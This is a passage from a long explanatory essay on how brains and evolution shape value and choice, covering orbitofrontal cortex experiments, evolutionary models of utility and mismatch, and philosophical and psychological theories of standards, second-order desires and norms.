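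Electrical stimulation provides evidence that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex helps cause choices. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), a weak current made individual offers more valuable to monkeys and biased their choices predictably, while a strong current made their choices more erratic. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation can also disrupt the comparison of two offers while leaving their values intact. In people, Nathalie Camille and colleagues found that patients with damage to the region made intransitive choices among foods more often than healthy people did.

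Results from rodents are less consistent. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, shut down the middle part of the region in rats and saw no change in how the animals chose between goods. They had earlier found the same for the outer part. The inactivation worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a different task. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, silenced the outer part in mice choosing between juices and found that the animals' exchange rates shifted erratically. Some rodent experiments have also found separate groups of cells for the amount of food and the delay before it arrives, but no cells that combine the two.

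The rat results are evidence against the claim that every mammal represents value on a common scale only in the orbitofrontal cortex. They are weaker evidence against the existence of a common scale, because *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists value signals in at least three other brain regions. But a theory that allows the scale to be in any region, or in several at once, is harder to refute.

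### Choices that no single scale explains

Adding a poor third option can change an animal's choice between two good ones, and waiting alone can reverse its ranking of them. Neither would happen if each option had one fixed value for an animal in a given state. For example, an animal might value a meal at its size divided by one plus the delay in minutes, a pattern called *hyperbolic discounting*. Four seeds now are worth 4 to it and six seeds in a minute are worth 3, so it takes the four. If both meals are ten minutes further off, they are worth about 0.36 and 0.50, so it prefers the six. Once those ten minutes have passed, it will switch to the four, although it has learned nothing new.

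Spurrett accepts such findings. He says that no organism ranks all its options completely and consistently, because doing so takes too many resources. An animal may first choose between foraging and resting, and only then between kinds of food. It may flee whenever danger passes a threshold, without comparing its options. Different parts of the brain may hold their own rough copies of a value, and these can differ. So an omnivore with a simple life might rank its foods finely but have only crude rules for when to stop eating.

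The argument is sensible biology, but it is hard to test because it can explain either outcome. If an animal has consistent preferences, the benefits exceeded the costs, and if it does not, the costs were too high. To test it, biologists would need to estimate the costs independently, for instance from the energy the relevant neurons use, and then predict which species have finer preferences.

### Why worth depends on circumstances

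Some of the inconsistency may come from limits on how neurons fire. A neuron has a maximum firing rate, and its rate varies even when the input is the same, so it can distinguish only a limited number of levels of worth. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* (2018) presents this limit as a reason for a brain to code worth relative to its context. Robson and Robalino compare the problem to choosing the range on a voltmeter. If the range is too high, the needle barely moves, and if it is too low, the needle sticks at the top.

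Their model makes the point exact. A bird compares two patches of seed, but registers only which of several bands each patch falls into. If the patches fall into different bands, it picks the better one. If they fall into the same band, it guesses, and is wrong half the time. Suppose there is one threshold, dividing the patches into two bands, and a share ξ of patches falls below it. The chance of a mistake is

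½ξ² + ½(1 − ξ)²

The chance of a mistake is smallest, at one quarter, when ξ is one half, so the threshold should be at the median patch. With N thresholds, the chance is smallest when every band holds an equal share of patches, and it falls to 1/[2(N + 1)], or 5% with nine thresholds.

The bird can then value a patch by the number of thresholds it passes. That number depends on how the patch ranks among those the bird has been meeting, not only on how much seed it holds. The thresholds can adjust by a simple rule that moves the edges of a band slightly closer together whenever a patch falls into it. Common kinds of patch therefore end up in narrow bands, where the bird can tell them apart.

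Robson and Robalino simulated nine thresholds over 100,000 rounds and made the outcomes much better on average after the first 20,000. The model implies that the average patch passes 4.5 thresholds at first, about 7.8 just after the improvement, and 4.5 again once the thresholds have adjusted. A bird that kept its old thresholds would choose the worse patch about 14% of the time instead of 5%. The same rule implies that a bird will rate an ordinary patch more highly after a lean week than after a good one.

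If people also feel this kind of value, the happiness that good fortune brings should fade. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Michigan and California were about equally satisfied with their lives, though the Michigan students expected Californians to be happier. The finding fits the model, but it relies on self-reports, so using it as support requires the extra assumption that people are reporting on the neural signal.

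Recordings from monkeys support part of the model. Rustichini and colleagues confirm that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex adapt to the range of offers, so the same change in firing covers a small range in one setting and a large range in another. But the firing rises in nearly a straight line with the amount of juice, even when most offers are small, whereas the model predicts a steeper rise where offers are common. They calculate that for neurons with straight-line responses, adapting to the range gives the monkey the best juice it can expect, and that this benefit is larger than the loss from the straight-line response.

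Neurons can adapt to the range of rewards on offer without changing what an animal prefers. Suppose a monkey is offered 0 to 2 drops of one juice and 0 to 5 of another, and picks the juice whose neurons fire more. One drop of the first would then match 2.5 drops of the second, or 5 drops if the second range doubled. Rustichini and colleagues tested this in 220 sessions by halving or doubling the range of one juice partway through. Uncorrected adaptation should have changed the exchange rate by a factor of two, but the ratio of the exchange rates in the two halves of a session averaged 1.006. Some later stage of the decision must therefore correct for the range.

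The correction may fail for more complicated choices. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* (2024) studies gambles, where the brain has to combine a possible gain and a possible loss into a single value. Some neurons represent each attribute, and others combine them. The paper finds that changes in the connections between these two groups best predict both how the neurons adapt and how choices shift between contexts. The weight of a loss against a gain depends on the other gains and losses on offer, whereas monkeys choosing between two juices kept the same exchange rate when the range changed.

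## Why evolution gave animals goals other than reproduction

A finch can weigh water against seeds and danger without considering how many chicks it will raise. Yet natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so it is puzzling that animals want food, warmth and company for their own sake. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why a rational creature would not have offspring as its only terminal goal and treat food as a means to it. A finch may lack this goal simply because it has no idea what a descendant is, but that does not explain why people, who know where children come from, still eat because they are hungry.

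### Evolution as the principal, the animal as its agent

Economists have borrowed an answer from their theory of the firm. The owner of a firm, the *principal*, wants profit, but her manager, the *agent*, knows far more about running the business day to day. The owner cannot dictate every decision, so she writes a contract that makes the manager want to do what is good for the firm. Robson and Robalino use an analogy they credit to the economist Ken Binmore, in which evolution is the owner, the individual animal is the manager, and the animal's utility function is the contract.

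*The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) explains that evolution's "wishes" are a metaphor for natural selection. Animals inherit different utility functions and so leave different numbers of offspring, and the type with the highest expected fitness comes to dominate the population. If mutation supplies enough variety, an economist can therefore predict where selection will end up by working out which utility function maximises fitness. This method also assumes that a type's success does not depend on which other types are present. That is reasonable for a taste for fat but doubtful for a wish for high rank, since not everyone can rank highly.

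The analogy works because useful information comes from both evolutionary history and the animal's own experience. Over thousands of generations, animals that liked energy-rich food left more offspring, so an inherited liking for it reflects far more experience than one animal could gather. But it can't reflect where the food is this week. Robson and Robalino imagine a forager that needs several foods and can look for each in several places. If the best places never changed, selection could fix the whole routine. If they change too fast for that, the best design is an animal that likes a balanced diet and finds out for itself where to look. When insects move from the pool to the wood, the same liking leads the animal to look for them in the wood. In Robson and Samuelson's example, people have an inborn pleasure in relieving hunger, but not in buying breakfast at a drive-through.

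### Two options and one short life

This still doesn't explain why the inherited liking is for food. An animal could in principle want only offspring, try different foods, and keep to whichever was followed by more offspring. Robson and Robalino show the problem with this strategy using an example. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B has the reverse odds. An animal that wants only offspring, and doesn't know at first which option is better, tries each once. It then commits to the one that yielded more, or chooses at random if they tied.

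| Trial of A | Trial of B | Probability | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 | coin toss |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 | coin toss |
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | B |

The animal settles on A with probability 4/9 + ½ × 4/9, which is 2/3. A averages 5/3 offspring and B averages 4/3, so the experimenter averages

2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9

or about 1.56. An animal born with a preference for A always chooses it and averages 5/3, or about 1.67. The gap looks small, but it compounds. If the two types start out equally common, those born preferring A outnumber the experimenters by about two to one after ten generations.

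More trials would help the experimenter, but slowly. With three tries at each option, it would still pick the wrong one about 21% of the time. An animal cannot have many tries, because in a stable population a couple produces only two surviving offspring on average. Offspring arrive too rarely and too late for an animal to learn from them what to eat. Selection avoids this problem because it works on many lives at once. Animals born preferring B average 4/3 offspring and gradually disappear, without any animal having to work out which option is better.

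The inborn preference wins only if A stays better. Suppose the two options swap odds every generation. Over two generations, the animals born preferring A multiply by 5/3 × 4/3, or about 2.2, while the experimenters multiply by 14/9 × 14/9, or about 2.4. Inherited wants are therefore worth having for things that stay good for a long time, such as food and water.

### Offspring plus a term for the action

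A real animal has both inherited guidance and information of its own, and Rayo and Robson worked out how a utility function should combine them. In their model, the animal's fitness *y* depends on its action *x* and on a state of the world that nobody observes directly. Past selection provides one clue, *s*, about that state, and the animal's senses provide another, *t*.

Rayo and Robson consider two simple designs and reject both. If the animal were born knowing *s*, it could want only offspring and work out the rest. But nobody is born knowing, for example, that a mate with a compatible immune system will have healthier children, though people do seem to find that such mates smell good. If instead the utility function specified the right action for every possible *t*, the animal would be an automaton with an immense list of instructions. Rayo and Robson dismiss this design on the grounds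 that an animal able to draw inferences would be more efficient, but they admit that this reason is speculative.

They are left with an animal that does not know *s*, draws its own conclusions from *t*, and has a utility function that selection has adjusted to *s*. They prove that such an animal will choose the best action in the light of both clues if its utility is

U = y + α(x, s)

The term α represents a like or dislike of the action itself, regardless of its outcome. The proof requires that a higher reading of either clue makes higher states more likely, that a higher state increases the benefit of doing more of each action, and that each action has diminishing returns. If there are several actions, doing more of one must not reduce the benefit of doing more of another.

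The goal of producing offspring is not enough on its own. An animal that maximises expected offspring using only *t* takes the same action whatever *s* is, but the best action rises with *s*. Its choice can therefore be right for at most one value of *s*.

An example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that an animal has to decide how much fat to put on before winter, and that its fitness falls with the square of the distance between its fat and the ideal amount. The best choice is then a weighted average of the clues,

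x = λs + (1 − λ)t

where λ is the share of the total precision that belongs to the inherited clue. Rayo and Robson show that an animal will choose this amount if its utility is

U = y − [λ ÷ (1 − λ)] × (x − s)²

In an example with invented numbers, an animal's inherited clue indicates 10 units of fat, its own reading of the autumn weather indicates 4, and the inherited clue is three times as precise. The weight on the inherited clue, λ, is then 3/4, so the animal should put on 8.5 units. An animal that cared only about offspring would rely on its reading of the weather and put on 4. The animal with the extra term feels uncomfortable when it is far from 10, and with a weight of 3 on that discomfort, it puts on 8.5. If the errors in the inherited clue have a variance of 1 and those in the animal's reading a variance of 3, the average loss of fitness is 3 for the animal that wants only offspring,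 1 for an automaton that always aims for the inherited figure, and 0.75 for the animal that combines the two.

The extra term disappears if the animal's own information is perfect, and it alone determines the animal's choices if that information is worthless. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island. Rivers are the greater danger overall because the hiker has to cross so many, but hikers worry more about polar bears. A strong inborn fear of large animals with fangs rarely keeps the hiker from doing anything worthwhile. Crossing a river is often worthwhile, and the hiker on the bank is in the best position to judge when it is.

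Rayo and Robson point out that the formula's split between offspring and other wants is not unique. Because *y* itself depends on the action and the state, the same utility could be written without mentioning offspring. The formula therefore does not show that animals have a wish for offspring with other wants added to it. The animal in their model must also forecast how each action will affect its fitness, which would be difficult for a finch. The result is best read as a proof that a creature can be good at calculating and still do better with likes and dislikes that its calculations do not justify.

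### Why a steak on the grill is hard to refuse

In Rayo and Robson's model, the animal lacks a piece of information but reasons flawlessly with the information it has. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, instead assume that the animal's reasoning is faulty. Their animal can accept or refuse an option, such as a meal, and each choice gives it some chance of surviving to breed. It estimates both chances from noisy signals but must treat all signals the same way, however reliable they are.

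In one example, an animal offered food can tell exactly what its chance of surviving is if it accepts, which may be anything from 0 to 1. Its chance if it refuses is always 1/3, but its signal about this is pure noise. If survival has a utility of 1 and eating has none, the animal survives half the time. The best utility for eating is 1/3, which raises survival to about 52.5%. Perfect judgement would raise it to 55.6%, so a taste for food recovers nearly half of the survival lost to the bad signal.

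Tastes of this kind correct mistakes, so their strength depends on how badly the animal misjudges an action when it is close to undecided, and need not match how good the action is for fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why many people fear snakes even after hearing that a swamp is safe, while few people fear mushrooms. Suppose that each walk through a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and that a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is twice as likely to kill on any one occasion, but someone who eats it almost always falls ill, survives and never eats it again. The walker gets no such warning, and after 1,000 walks the chance of having died is about 63%. An inborn fear is therefore most useful against dangers that are likely to kill people before they learn from experience to avoid them.

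They explain temptation in a similar way. A hunter usually has decent evidence about whether today's hunt is too dangerous, but poor evidence about whether he can afford to skip a meal, since famine may follow many good years. He should therefore rely on his judgement when deciding whether to hunt, but largely ignore it when a steak is in front of him. A moderate liking for steak combined with displeasure at leaving a visible steak uneaten can produce both behaviours, which a single fixed liking cannot. In their worked example, eating steak has a utility of 1/8 and refusing a steak in front of him has a utility of −1/4. The incentive to eat steak is therefore 1/8 when he is deciding whether to set out, and 3/8 when the steak is in front of him.

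On this account, temptation itself is useful, and the inner struggle it causes is a by-product. People put the cashews back in the pantry so that they don't have to see and resist them. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that impatience, such as an animal's preference for four seeds now over six in a minute, explains this less well. They point to people who hide junk food that they could eat within moments either way, and say that someone who is certain to keep to a diet may still avoid looking at cake. These observations favour the theory over impatience alone, but they come from everyday life, not experiments.

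A revised version of Rayo and Robson's paper likewise rejects the common view that the strength of a preference is proportional to its contribution to fitness. Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that utilities fill gaps in an animal's predictions, but object to concluding that pleasure is unrelated to fitness. If animals tend to underestimate how good the best actions are and how bad the worst ones are, filling the gaps will make good actions pleasant and bad ones unpleasant. Korb and Brumley also suggest that feelings steered animals before any animal could predict much, in which case feelings must have matched fitness from the start. In their simulations, the correlation between pleasure and fitness was positive, negative or absent depending on how the agents misjudged their chances, but the positive and negative correlations were only about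 0.01 in size.

Their objection is sound, but it applies only weakly to Samuelson and Swinkels, who expected actions of high average value to carry high utility. Both sides can agree that eating is pleasant because it was good for the animals' ancestors, and that how pleasant it is also depends on how much those ancestors would have misjudged its value without the pleasure.

### Primary and secondary values

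Pugh had reached a similar division of labour in the 1970s by thinking about computers. The designer of his decision systems had to supply both a model of the world, to predict the outcome of each possible action, and a formula to score those outcomes. A system that rewrote its own ultimate scoring criteria would almost certainly stop serving the designer's purposes. Animals largely build and improve their own models of the world, but Pugh argued that selection had supplied their criteria, which he called *primary values*. People experience these values as sensations such as pain, hunger, joy and shame, each of which counts for or against an outcome on a common scale of pleasure and displeasure.

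He thought that brains also differ from his computers, which predict an outcome and then score it. In people, the pain of a burn is part of the experience, so they remember it along with everything else. When a child burned by a stove later imagines touching it, the imagined scene already includes the pain. This also leads people to take the badness of pain as a plain fact about the world, so they rarely argue about primary values.

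Working out every pleasure and pain that each action would lead to takes too long, so people also rely on *secondary values*, which are rules of thumb, habits and principles that they work out from experience or learn from others. Pugh compared them to the values of chess pieces. The only aim in chess is checkmate, but a player who counts a rook as five pawns and a bishop as three can turn down a bad exchange without calculating to the end of the game. Rayo and Robson give money as an example of something people want as a means. People are so familiar with money that they respond to it almost automatically. Researchers once thought they could not distinguish this response from the response to sex on brain scans, but a later experiment found subtle differences.

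By Pugh's measure, a secondary value is good if it leads to outcomes that the primary values score highly. Selection shaped primary values such as hunger according to their effects on fitness, but fitness is not a goal against which a person can check them. A chess player values her rook at five points, but she will give it up when she sees a forced win, because her goal is checkmate. By contrast, a person still wants a second dessert even when she sees that it will do nothing for her descendants.

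### When a proxy stops paying

Food, company and a safe distance from bears are proxies for fitness that animals evolved to want. *Mismatch* occurs when conditions change and wanting a proxy no longer promotes fitness.

Sweet taste is the standard example. For most of human history, sweet things were mainly ripe fruit and honey, which were scarce and full of energy, so a strong liking for sweetness led people to food worth eating. Shops now sell more sugar than anyone can use, as well as sweeteners that provide the taste with almost no energy. The liking has not changed, because tastes evolve over many generations and supermarkets appeared within one or two.

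The animal preparing for winter can understand a new situation and still put on too much fat. Suppose that food is now plentiful all year and the animal correctly infers from its surroundings that the ideal amount of fat is 2 units. Its utility function still has a weight of 3 on being close to 10, so it puts on 8 units. Samuelson and Swinkels give a human example, in which people reasonably believe that they are much less likely to starve than their ancestors were, but many still struggle not to eat too much. They treat this as mismatch, unlike the extra pull of a visible steak, which they think would have been useful all along.

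Mismatch also differs from the ordinary misfiring of a mechanism that works well overall. Pugh describes a little girl who looks after a puppy because it is cute. She knows it is not a baby, and caring for it does not help spread her genes, but the same tendency will make her care for babies. A more discriminating mechanism might never have arisen, or might have failed to respond to some babies. Errors like hers would have occurred in any period. Her tenderness would be a mismatch if the world were so full of puppies or dolls that the tendency no longer helped spread her genes on balance.

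As incomes rose in the modern period, people could afford to raise more children, but they had fewer. Rayo and Robson take this as *prima facie* evidence that people readily give up expected offspring for other things they want, and they name contraception as one of the changes that may have weakened the link between people's desires and reproduction. When sex regularly led to babies, a desire for sex and affection for the babies were enough to keep people reproducing, and a separate desire for many descendants would have added little. Contraception lets people satisfy the desire for sex without having children.

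The fall in births does not by itself prove a mismatch. Rayo and Robson count offspring adjusted for quality, and parents who invest heavily in each of two children might end up with more descendants than parents who have six. Researchers would have to count grandchildren and later generations to find out. But this trade-off is unlikely to explain why some couples choose to have no children.

Pugh thought that social motives were also poorly suited to modern conditions. In a small community where everyone knows everyone, the wish for admiration makes people cooperate, since a bad reputation lasts. In a large city, most encounters are between strangers who will not meet again, so the same wish does less to make people cooperate, and society has to rely more on police and courts.

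### One utility function or many mechanisms

The philosopher Jack Vromen doubts that evolution produced anything like the utility functions in these models. He mainly criticizes Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), which presents an earlier version of the argument from two options. In Robson's model, an individual faces two gambles with unknown odds. It tries them in turn, keeps a running total of the difference in their yields, and commits to the gamble that has yielded more once the difference is large enough. Robson showed that this simple rule, applied to a utility based on the expected number of offspring, lets the individual adapt quickly to whatever the odds are.

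Vromen argues in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that the rule is not so simple, because keeping an accurate running total over a long period takes a good memory, and Robson holds that preferences evolved before that kind of reasoning. An animal with no memory might repeat an action that felt good enough and switch after one that did not, and it could go on switching for ever, even with the right utility function. Robson also showed that any rule that does best under all odds must contain his utility function implicitly. Vromen replies that "implicitly" means only that the choices fit the function, which is also true of an animal whose genes fix its every response. Similarly, a made-up reward can fit the pebble-dropping crow's behaviour without explaining it.

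He also objects that Robson's favoured design competes only against automata, when there is no evidence that our ancestors ever competed with such creatures. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby propose a different alternative, a mind with many specialised mechanisms that each deal with one recurring problem, such as finding a mate or avoiding predators. People often fail a test of the logical rule that if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false. They do much better when the same test asks them to catch someone cheating on a bargain, so Cosmides and Tooby infer that there is a special mechanism for detecting cheats. A specialised mechanism can be faster and make fewer mistakes than a general problem-solver, and a set of them can also be flexible, because different circumstances switch on different mechanisms. On this view, the mechanisms produce desires for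 particular things, and these desires can change during a person's life, whereas Robson treats them as fixed inputs to choice.

Robson's view has the advantage that an animal has less to store. With 20 possible meals, it needs 20 utilities, but it would need 190 separate instructions to cover every pair. Vromen asks why an automaton should have to store its instructions in pairs, and points out that comparing utilities also takes effort every time the animal makes a choice.

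Much of the economists' case holds despite this criticism. The example of options A and B requires only that animals can inherit something that makes A attractive, which could be a specialised mechanism as easily as an entry in a general utility function. Mismatch does not require a general utility function either, since evolutionary psychologists also expect it when a mechanism meets conditions unlike those in which it evolved. The point about desires does not apply to Pugh's theory, because he held that people inherit only the system that generates sensations and that their particular motives develop through experience. Vromen also does not solve the problem of how an animal with specialised mechanisms decides between thirst and fear when they call for different movements. Recordings from monkeys choosing between juices suggest that some brains use a common measure for part of this task.

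The serious doubts concern Robson's more ambitious claim that people have a fixed, general utility function over goods and reason freely about how to satisfy it. Vromen allows that Robson's conclusions may still be right, and that a general problem-solver could have been a net advantage if our ancestors kept meeting entirely new situations. A model of two gambles cannot show whether they did, which requires evidence about the past. Evolutionary psychologists need such evidence as well, and Vromen notes that the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused them, too, of telling just-so stories. But Vromen credits them with testing their proposed mechanisms in experiments.

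## Standards and ideals

The utility functions that economists derive from evolution rank an animal's possible actions. People also judge their own wants. The nurse who gave a patient the wrong dose reported the mistake, but still condemned her wish to keep quiet. Her preference for reporting explains what she did, but not why she thought less of herself for having been tempted.

Standards differ from preferences in that a person can violate a standard by doing what she most wants. If a shopper who supposedly prefers tea keeps buying coffee, an economist will conclude that she prefers coffee. But if a man who thinks stealing is wrong takes a wallet, he may still hold that standard, and his guilt afterwards suggests that he does.

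Many standards also rule out trade-offs. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) imagined a father who suddenly feels a desire to kill the son he loves. Frankfurt held that the desire gives the father no reason at all to do so, because he allows it no place among his priorities. An ordinary preference would give him a weak reason, which his love would outweigh. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) found a similar attitude when they asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. People thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he then saved the boy. Other standards do give way, as when a punctual person arrives late because they stopped to help an injured cyclist.

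Frankfurt's best-known example, from 1971, is a pair of drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. The *unwilling addict* hates his craving and wants it not to move him, but it does. The other, whom Frankfurt called a *wanton*, never considers whether he wants his craving to move him. A theory of standards should explain what the unwilling addict has that the wanton lacks, and why it fails to stop him from taking the drug.

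### Loops that set other loops

William Powers (1973), in *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, built his theory from feedback loops like the thermostat's. Suppose a second device in the building compares the monthly fuel bill with a budget, and lowers the thermostat's setting from 20°C to 18°C when the bill is too high. The second device's output is then the thermostat's reference value. Powers proposed that the nervous system stacks many loops in this way, with the control of muscles at the bottom and a person's idea of who she is at the top.

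The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier used the upper levels of this hierarchy to explain standards. For the nurse, the ideal of being a good nurse sets the principle of admitting mistakes. That principle sets a plan to tell the doctor, and the plan sets her finger movements on the telephone.

Carver and Scheier held that people compare themselves with their standards mainly when their attention turns inward. An experiment by Edward Diener and Mark Wallbom (1976) supports this. Students took a timed test alone and were told to stop at a bell. Some sat facing a mirror and heard a recording of their own voice, and 7% of them kept working after the bell, compared with about 71% of the other students. The experiment was small. Both groups knew the rule, so the mirror and recording probably affected whether students applied it to themselves.

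Carver and Scheier added a loop that tracks how fast the gap between conduct and standard is closing. Progress feels good when it is faster than expected and bad when it is slower, however wide the gap. Someone can therefore be happy pursuing an ideal she will never reach.

On this theory, the unwilling addict has two loops with different reference values for the same quantity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his craving pulls his daily intake *x* towards 10 units and his resolution pulls it towards 0. Each pull grows with the distance from its target, but the craving is nine times as strong. His intake settles where the pulls balance:

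9 × (10 − x) = 1 × x

This gives an intake of 9 units. The conflict continues because neither loop reaches its target. The wanton has no such conflict because it has no second loop.

The theory has more trouble explaining why the craving is foreign to the addict and his resolution to resist it is not. Powers could answer that the resolution comes from a higher loop. But a loop is higher only in the sense that it sets the reference values of other loops, and a severe addiction does this too. An addict may choose his job, his friends and his route home to suit the drug. By this test, the craving would be his standard even though he hates it.

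### Desires about desires

Frankfurt's own theory relies on *second-order desires*, which are desires to have, or not to have, some other desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, while wanting never to act on it. The unwilling addict has a stronger kind of second-order desire, a *second-order volition*, because he wants his desire to stay off the drug to be the one that moves him. The wanton has no second-order volitions, and Frankfurt thought that small children and all nonhuman animals have none either.

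In his later lectures, Frankfurt described this as a choice between accepting a desire and rejecting it. People accept most of their desires without noticing. A rejected desire can still force a person to act, but it has no legitimate authority over him. An addict who rejects his desire for a drug therefore acts against his will when he takes it, even though he is acting on his strongest desire.

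Frankfurt also used second-order desires to explain what it is to care about something. A man who cares about staying sober wants to keep wanting it, and tries to revive the desire when it fades. Sobriety is then a value for him, in the sense of a lasting concern. By contrast, he would not mind losing an idle desire, such as wanting to flick away a crumb.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If an addict's craving needs his approval before it counts as his own, his wish to be rid of the craving would seem to need approval too, and so on without end. Frankfurt answers that approval can stop when the person is *wholehearted*, meaning that no higher-level desire opposes the one in question. An addict who rejects his craving without any doubt therefore needs no further approval. A brainwashed man could also be wholehearted, but Frankfurt accepted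 this kind of result because he held that whether a desire is someone's own depends on his present attitude to it, not on how he came to have it.

A second-order volition can exist without a standard. An addict might want to be rid of his craving only because the drug is expensive, without thinking the craving unacceptable. The nurse's standard also applies to other nurses, whereas a second-order volition concerns only a person's own will. Frankfurt's theory explains well why the addict sides against his own craving, but it doesn't by itself explain why he feels ashamed.

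### A layer that monitors, and where its measures come from

Engineers have a practical reason to build a system that judges itself. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Sloman (2008) argued that it is often simpler to add a mechanism that monitors and corrects a controller than to design a controller for every circumstance. The monitor can switch between controllers as conditions change, improve one without disturbing the rest, or build a new one when none is adequate. Sloman called this *meta-management* to stress that the extra layer controls as well as monitors.

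One task of meta-management is to manage alarms. An alarm mechanism detects emergencies by fast, crude pattern matching, so it sometimes goes off for no good reason. Meta-management can then raise the threshold an alarm must pass before it interrupts what the agent is doing. Some disruptive states last for years, dormant but easy to reawaken. Sloman's examples include grief, jealousy and obsessive ambition.

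A craving fits this description. The addict walks past the bar where he used to buy the drug, and the craving takes over his attention. His monitoring layer detects it and classes it as unacceptable, but cannot raise the threshold for attention enough to keep it out. The wanton may detect his craving just as well but have no standard to judge it by. Because monitoring, judging and controlling are separate jobs, the theory can explain why an addict who has failed to suppress his craving may still avoid the drug by taking another route home. The theory also allows that he may be wrong about himself, since Sloman treats introspection as a kind of perception, which can err.

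The monitoring theory offers a different response to Watson's regress. Sloman describes software by Catriona Kennedy in which several monitors watch a main program and one another. If an intruder alters one monitor, another restores its original code. No monitor has final authority, so a mind might judge its own motives without containing a final judge. However, Kennedy's monitors learn what is normal during training and correct departures from it. An addict's craving may be normal for him, so the standard by which he condemns it must come from somewhere else.

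Minsky thought that such measures come from other people. He used the word *imprimer* for a person to whom a child has become attached. Carol's shame at her mother's reproach lowered the priority of her goal, whereas pride at her mother's praise would have raised it. Minsky proposed that these changes require two signals together, the praise or blame and the presence of an imprimer. He gave an evolutionary reason for the second signal. If strangers could change a child's goals by praising her, they could make her want whatever suited them, and she would be less likely to survive.

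An older child can do without the imprimer's presence because she builds a model of how her mother would react and consults it when she is alone. She may experience this model as conscience. If another part of her mind gains control of the mechanism that raises and lowers goals, she can praise and blame herself. She may then replace some of the values she took from her parents, but those that remain can conflict with the new ones.

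According to Minsky's theory, the addict feels shame because he imagines how a sister he admires would look at him, and condemns the craving as she would. The shame may fail to stop him because the craving never depended on anyone's praise. The theory also implies that an addict whose admired friends all took the drug might feel no shame about it.

There is little evidence for this mechanism. Minsky knew of no evidence for it from brain research. He relied partly on John Bowlby, who found that infants become attached to people who respond to them quickly and intensely, including other children who have never fed them. This finding supports Minsky's claim about whom children become attached to, but not his claim that attachment changes their goals in a way that ordinary reward does not.

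### Inherited or learned norms

The rule that nurses should own up to their mistakes is a *norm*, a standard that the members of a group share and enforce on one another. In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich (2006) proposed that people inherit mechanisms for acquiring and applying norms, but not the norms themselves. In their model, one mechanism identifies the norms of the surrounding group and works out their content. Another stores them and motivates the person to comply and to punish those who don't. Sripada and Stich pointed out that every known society has norms, that children acquire them reliably, and that people often make sacrifices to follow and enforce them.

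In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the philosopher Allan Gibbard distinguished accepting a norm from being in its grip. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, many people obeyed an experimenter who told them to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. Gibbard thought that they accepted a norm against hurting people but were in the grip of norms of cooperation and obedience. Accepting a norm requires language, which being in its grip may not, because acceptance is largely a readiness to defend the norm in open discussion and to be moved by what one defends. He suggested that this capacity evolved because people who could talk through what to do in situations they weren't currently facing coordinated better when those situations arose. The unwilling addict accepts a norm of sobriety, since he would defend it to anyone who asked, but the norm does not have enough of a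 grip on him.

*Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* also assumes an inherited disposition. It cites findings that the brain's reward circuits become active when people comply with local norms, and infers that evolution made compliance a goal in itself. This is weak evidence, because money produces similar activity and people have to learn to want money. In the paper's model, each individual weighs the satisfaction of complying against material gain. That may describe politeness well, but it implies that people would break any norm for a large enough gain.

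The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejected inherited machinery for norms. She divided the behaviour that needs explaining into three kinds. Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, summarise them:

- *Compliance*: people act in ways that win approval and avoid disapproval.
- *Enforcement*: people react well to behaviour they like and badly to behaviour they dislike.
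- *Commentary*: people use words such as "ought" and "wrong" to judge what they and others do.

Heyes argued that compliance and enforcement rest partly on automatic processes, such as learning from reward, that people inherit and share with many other species. In her account, explicit reasoning about what is allowed or forbidden comes from culture, and children learn it by dealing with other people. On this view, Carol's mother might influence her more than a stranger simply because far more of what Carol enjoys has come from her mother.

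Birch (2023), in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*, agreed with Heyes that culture shapes explicit reasoning about norms but found her account of the automatic side too sparse. Westra and Evans objected to Heyes's plan to define norm psychology by behaviour instead of rules. They argued that people can comply only with a rule, so a definition based on compliance seems to bring rules back in. Heyes (2023) replied in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, agreeing with them that compliant behaviour is almost as varied as human behaviour in general. That concession makes it hard to see how an observer could recognise compliance without knowing the rule.

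### What children enforce and copy

Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) showed young children a made-up game called "daxing". An adult demonstrated the right way to dax and marked another action as a mistake. A puppet then announced that it would dax and made that mistake. Three-year-olds often protested, some of them in general terms such as "It doesn't go like that", although the puppet's mistake did them no harm. Two-year-olds protested less clearly.

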